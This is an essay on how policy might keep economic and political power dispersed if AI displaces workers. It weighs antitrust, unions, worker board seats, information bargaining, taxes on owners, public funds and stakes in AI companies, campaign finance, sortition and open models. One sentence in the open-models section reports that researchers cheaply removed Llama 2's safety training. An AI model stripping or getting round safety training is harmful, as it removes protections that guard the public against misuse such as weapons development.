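Speeches are weaker evidence than laws, and few people have yet lost work that they can clearly blame on AI. Politicians may talk more about compensation once many voters need it. They may also be discussing unemployment benefits and pensions in debates that never mention AI, which would not appear in this study's data. So far, the data show a link between automation by robots and right-wing populism, and very little demand from parties for redistribution in response to AI. It is too early to know whether displaced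 office workers will also turn to right-wing populism.

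## 1890 to 2026: attempts and proposals to keep power dispersed

Most current proposals for keeping power dispersed resemble earlier measures whose results are known. But nearly all of those operated in economies that needed most people's work. If that changed, a measure could fail in two ways. It might have nothing to act on, like a law that protects employees when a company has none. Or it might still work, but nobody would have the power to stop a government from repealing it.

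### Breaking up companies

The Sherman Act of 1890, the first American federal law against monopolies, had a political purpose as well as an economic one. Carvalho quotes its main author, Senator John Sherman, who argued that people who rejected kings in politics "should not endure a king over the production, transportation, and sale" of necessities.

Courts were slow to apply the Sherman Act to big companies. In 1895 the Supreme Court let one company keep nearly all American sugar refining, and in 1908 it ruled that a hat makers' union had broken the Act by organising a boycott. In 1911 it split Standard Oil into 34 companies. John D. Rockefeller kept a stake in each, and he grew richer as their share prices rose.

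Later antitrust enforcement had some effect on how much income went to workers. Tania Babina and colleagues studied 3,055 Justice Department antitrust lawsuits from 1971 to 2018. In industries that served local customers, employment rose by about 5 per cent in the states the lawsuits targeted, compared with the same industries elsewhere, and labour's share of income also rose. The result may not apply to AI, which companies sell worldwide.

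Since the 1970s, American authorities have judged mergers mainly by their effect on consumers. Carvalho wants them to consider how much of the economy one person controls. In his example, an investor buys 51 per cent of a $100 billion company. That company buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion but has a claim to only about 30 per cent of their profits. If the companies are in different industries, market-share figures will not show how much the investor controls.

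Competition law could outlast workers' bargaining power, because small firms want protection from large ones whether or not they employ anyone. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on rivalry within the elite like this. But competition law only keeps owners from combining, and gives displaced workers no replacement for the power to withhold their labour.

### Rights that come with a job

The Wagner Act of 1935 gave most American private-sector workers the right to form unions and required employers to bargain with them. Union membership rose from roughly one in eight non-farm workers to about a third after the Second World War. In surveys going back to 1936, Henry Farber and three other economists found that union households earned 10 to 20 per cent more than similar non-union households and that unions reduced inequality.

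Workers already had leverage when Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act in 1935, after a wave of strikes nationwide the year before. Many large employers ignored the Act until 1937, when strikers occupied General Motors' plants in Flint, Michigan, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. A 1938 Supreme Court ruling lets employers permanently replace workers who strike over pay, and Congress placed further restrictions on unions in 1947. By the mid-2020s, only about one worker in ten belonged to a union. If software did all of a company's work, the company would have no employees to bargain with under the Act.

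German law gives workers seats on the board that supervises a company's managers. They get a third of the seats in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000, although shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. In 1994 Germany abolished the one-third rule for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded just before and just after the change. Worker directors had no effect on wages or the labour share, and investment was, if anything, higher with them. This suggests that giving workers a minority of seats neither drives away capital nor shifts income to workers.

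Bell and Korinek propose giving workers more say over technology through unions and co-determination, in which workers share control of the company. That could slow displacement while companies still have large workforces. But German law bases workers' share of supervisory board seats on the number of employees. If a newly founded company used AI to cut its staff from 2,100 to 450, its workers would go from half the seats to none, even if revenue doubled.

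### Bargaining over information

People might keep some leverage by selling their knowledge collectively. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, start from the fact that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes the price of information towards zero. Writers and researchers have earned money from their work partly because copyright restricts copying and because extracting insights from a text takes effort. AI reduces that effort, so more of the value goes to whoever has the capital to exploit information on a large scale.

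They propose that organisations representing many producers negotiate with AI companies over payment and permitted uses. Independent writers who agree on a price may look like a cartel under competition law, so the three want regulators to state clearly when such joint bargaining is legal. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, given AI companies' political influence. They also doubt that open models would be enough, because these may lag behind the best systems and people need capital to profit from them.

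American musicians tried something similar in 1942, when their union, whose members were losing work to records and jukeboxes, stopped them from making recordings. The strike worked because the record companies needed new music. After more than two years, the last of the big companies agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts. The fund survives in a modified form, but it did not bring back the jobs that records had replaced.

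Producers of information may have less to withhold from AI companies. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies. If other courts agree about training, authors' leverage will come mainly from work they have not yet published. People could still bargain over information after mass displacement, since they don't need an employer to do so, but only while AI companies need new information from them. Developers already rely heavily on models that learn by practising tasks.

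### Taxing owners instead of workers

If wages shrink, governments collect less tax from them. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out how governments could replace the lost revenue in two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still do most of the consuming, so governments rely mainly on taxing consumption. A constant 25 per cent tax on purchases has the same effect as taking 20 per cent of all wages and 20 per cent of all existing wealth, because every pound buys a fifth less. Unlike a tax on investment returns, it doesn't discourage saving.

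In the second stage, AI systems or a few very rich owners reinvest almost everything, so little of the economy's output reaches ordinary consumers. Governments then have to tax capital directly. In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which is often put at about 4 per cent. A higher tax would pay people more now but leave less capital to grow.

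The consumption tax does little to disperse power. Someone with $100 billion who consumes $100 million a year would pay $25 million and could still buy companies with the remaining wealth. The tax is equivalent to a tax on wealth only for wealth that its owner eventually spends. Carvalho adds that a rich family could have its own robots grow food, cook and build, which would leave no purchases to tax.

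Governments have struggled to tax capital directly. According to the OECD, twelve of its members taxed people's net wealth in 1990 and only four did in 2017. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher rates for more profitable companies but says this would need global coordination. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, but in 2025 the United States persuaded the other G7 countries to exempt American-owned groups from the tax's main rules. If governments had to rely on taxing AI companies, the companies' home countries would have even more reason to seek exemptions.

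### Public funds and stakes in AI companies

Alaskans amended their state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not the principal. Since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no clear effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time.

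In 1999, 83 per cent of Alaska's voters opposed letting the state spend some of the Permanent Fund's earnings on its budget. But when oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor halved the fund's annual dividend from about $2,050 to about $1,020. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature had to approve the dividend each year. The constitution protected the fund's principal but did not guarantee a payment.

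Norway's fund pays no dividends to individuals. By convention, the government spends about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value the fund at $2.2 trillion and report that it now contributes more to the national budget than oil earnings. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* contrasts Norway with Britain, which spent its oil revenue, and proposes a British fund that would take a share of AI profits when public money or data helped create them.

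American proposals are larger. In July 2026 Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give the government 5 per cent of their shares, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Hill and Menke value these stakes at about $800 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the shares of every company with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue, according to Quartz (2026). McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, puts the resulting fund's expected value at $7 trillion. If the fund paid out 5 per cent a year, each American would receive about $1,000, compared with about $120 under Altman's version at the same rate.

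Even the larger payout, about $350 billion a year, is just over 2 per cent of what American employers pay their workers. It would replace lost wages only if AI companies became many times more valuable. Korinek and Lockwood see this dependence on company values as a strength, because the fund would grow when wages and tax revenue collapsed.

The commitment problem also makes it risky to take shares from existing companies, because a government that has taken half the shares once cannot easily convince investors that it won't do so again. A surprise tax on existing wealth would be efficient if nobody expected another, since it cannot discourage investment that has already been made.

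Sixty-nine percent of Americans supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026). Donald Trump told *TIME* "I might" when asked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). But Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

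### A payment, a share and a right

How well any of these benefits would survive depends partly on what it takes to withdraw them.

| Benefit | How people can lose it | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | A budget decision | Alaska's governor halved the dividend in 2016 |
| Shares people can sell | Sale or expropriation | Many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the early 1990s |
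| Shares people cannot sell | Expropriation or a change in the rules | Alaska Natives' regional corporations still restrict sales |
| Constitutional right | An amendment, or officials who ignore it | Louisiana removed nearly all its Black voters despite the Fifteenth Amendment |

Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold theirs, and a small group of businessmen soon controlled much of the country's industry. When the US Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims in 1971, it gave them shares in new corporations that owned land and money, but banned them from selling the shares for twenty years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it.

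Shares like these can survive workers' loss of leverage better than a payment can. A government can cut a payment by doing nothing at budget time, but to take shares it has to act against identifiable owners, who can go to court. A constitutional right is harder still to repeal, but a state may be able to get around it. The Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race, yet Louisiana used other rules to keep Black citizens from voting, and for decades the federal government did not stop it.

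A guaranteed income can strengthen leverage that people already have. The workmen Adam Smith described lost wage disputes partly because they could not last a week without pay, so a guaranteed income would have helped them hold out. But if an employer loses nothing when someone stays away, being able to hold out longer gives that person no leverage. A recipient in that position can still vote and donate to a campaign, but cannot make the government poorer or weaker by refusing to cooperate.

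### Elections and chance

Measures against the influence link pass the test more easily, because money can distort politics whether or not people work. In 2016, Brazil capped campaign spending in mayoral elections, with stricter limits in some towns than in others of similar size. Eric Avis and three other economists found that stricter limits attracted more candidates, lowered candidates' average wealth, and made incumbents less likely to win. They found no clear improvement in health or education services in the short run.

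Courts in the United States do not allow compulsory limits on campaign spending, so reformers there often propose public funding instead, as Bell and Korinek do. Since 2017 Seattle has sent each voter four $25 vouchers to give to local candidates. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen estimated that the programme increased the number of donors by about 350 per cent. But the programme does not restrict independent spending. Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group's campaign committee for the 2019 city council elections, in which most of the group's candidates lost.

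Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. Donors cannot finance a candidate's rise if nobody knows who will be picked. He accepts that these legislators would know less and would not have to face voters at the next election. But he thinks AI will make expertise less scarce, and that the main task will be to protect citizens from a narrow elite. However, the legislators might get that expertise from the companies they are supposed to restrain.

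Several countries have used randomly selected assemblies as advisers, though none chooses part of its national parliament by lot. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and the following year 66 per cent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. In France, an assembly of 150 citizens proposed 149 climate measures in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the assembly could only advise, and the government dropped or weakened many of the measures.

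### Tools for workers and models for everyone

Some researchers want to prevent displacement by changing the technology. Bell and Korinek suggest that the rules for public research funding should favour AI that assists people. In *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, Timcke (2025) wants governments to tax hiring and training no more heavily than investment in equipment and software.

From 1981 to 1985, Nordic graphic workers' unions and computer scientists designed page-layout software that would make use of typographers' skills, and tested their ideas at the Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet*. The project, called UTOPIA, influenced how designers involve users but did not lead to a widely used product. Publishers instead adopted desktop software that let people without a typographer's training lay out pages.

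Good evidence shows that AI can assist workers. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support staff and found that an AI assistant helped them solve about 15 per cent more problems per hour. Less experienced workers gained most, because the system suggested replies based on what the best staff did. But Korinek and Lockwood conclude that steering technology towards helping workers stops being effective once labour has lost most of its value. Steering can delay workers' loss of leverage, but it cannot replace the leverage they lose.

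Open-weight models could help disperse power even if labour loses its value. The US government did something similar in 1956, when it made the telephone monopoly AT&T license all its existing patents free of charge, including those on the transistor. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found a lasting increase in innovation in other industries but none in telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled the market. Open models may likewise help people build new businesses without weakening whoever owns the chips and data centres.

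Goldfarb argues that competition between models limits any single developer's power and that rules permitting open models would limit it further. He also warns that wide access could help people make advanced weapons. A company can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers and cut off those who misuse it, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. In 2023 three researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing. If open models trail the best ones by months, restrictions on a dangerous ability delay its spread by about that long. Defenders could use that time to fix security flaws in software, but it may be too short to prepare for a new biological weapon.

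Carvalho also wants other democracies to develop their own AI systems, so that the United States cannot dominate its allies. Airbus, which European governments backed from 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, took until 2003 to deliver more airliners than Boeing. Denmark's new AI supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips, so the country still depends on an American supplier.

### A state that owns the AI companies

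A government strong enough to take half of an industry from its owners could also use that industry for itself. Under Sanders's bill, seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would vote the public's shares. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* calls their influence over the industry sweeping. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have an incentive never to let the companies fail.

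Sanders's office says the commission would be independent, but such independence can be fragile. In January 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the labour board that the Wagner Act created, although the law allowed dismissal only for neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while the case continued, and the board lacked enough members to decide cases for most of that year. A president who controlled the commission in the same way would have a say in every leading AI company. Public ownership could then undo the benefits of competition, since the same shareholder would hold half of each rival.

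Even a small stake creates a conflict of interest, because the government would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may partly be seeking insurance against regulation. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Those benefits depend on whether the public controls the state. MGX, an investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched, had a gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares in November 2026 and has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Abu Dhabi is a monarchy, so its citizens cannot vote out the people who control that money.

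Norway limits the danger by investing its fund only abroad and capping its holding at 10 per cent of any company's voting shares. The government gets the income without running the country's businesses. The United States could not copy the first rule for AI, since most of the leading companies are American, but it could hold shares without votes. Private owners would then keep control, and the public would have a claim on the profits but no say in how the companies used their power. Giving each citizen a voting share would avoid both a powerful commission and a passive state, but few small shareholders vote. Carvalho's lottery is another way to choose the commissioners, but they would still have to decide what half of the AI industry should do.
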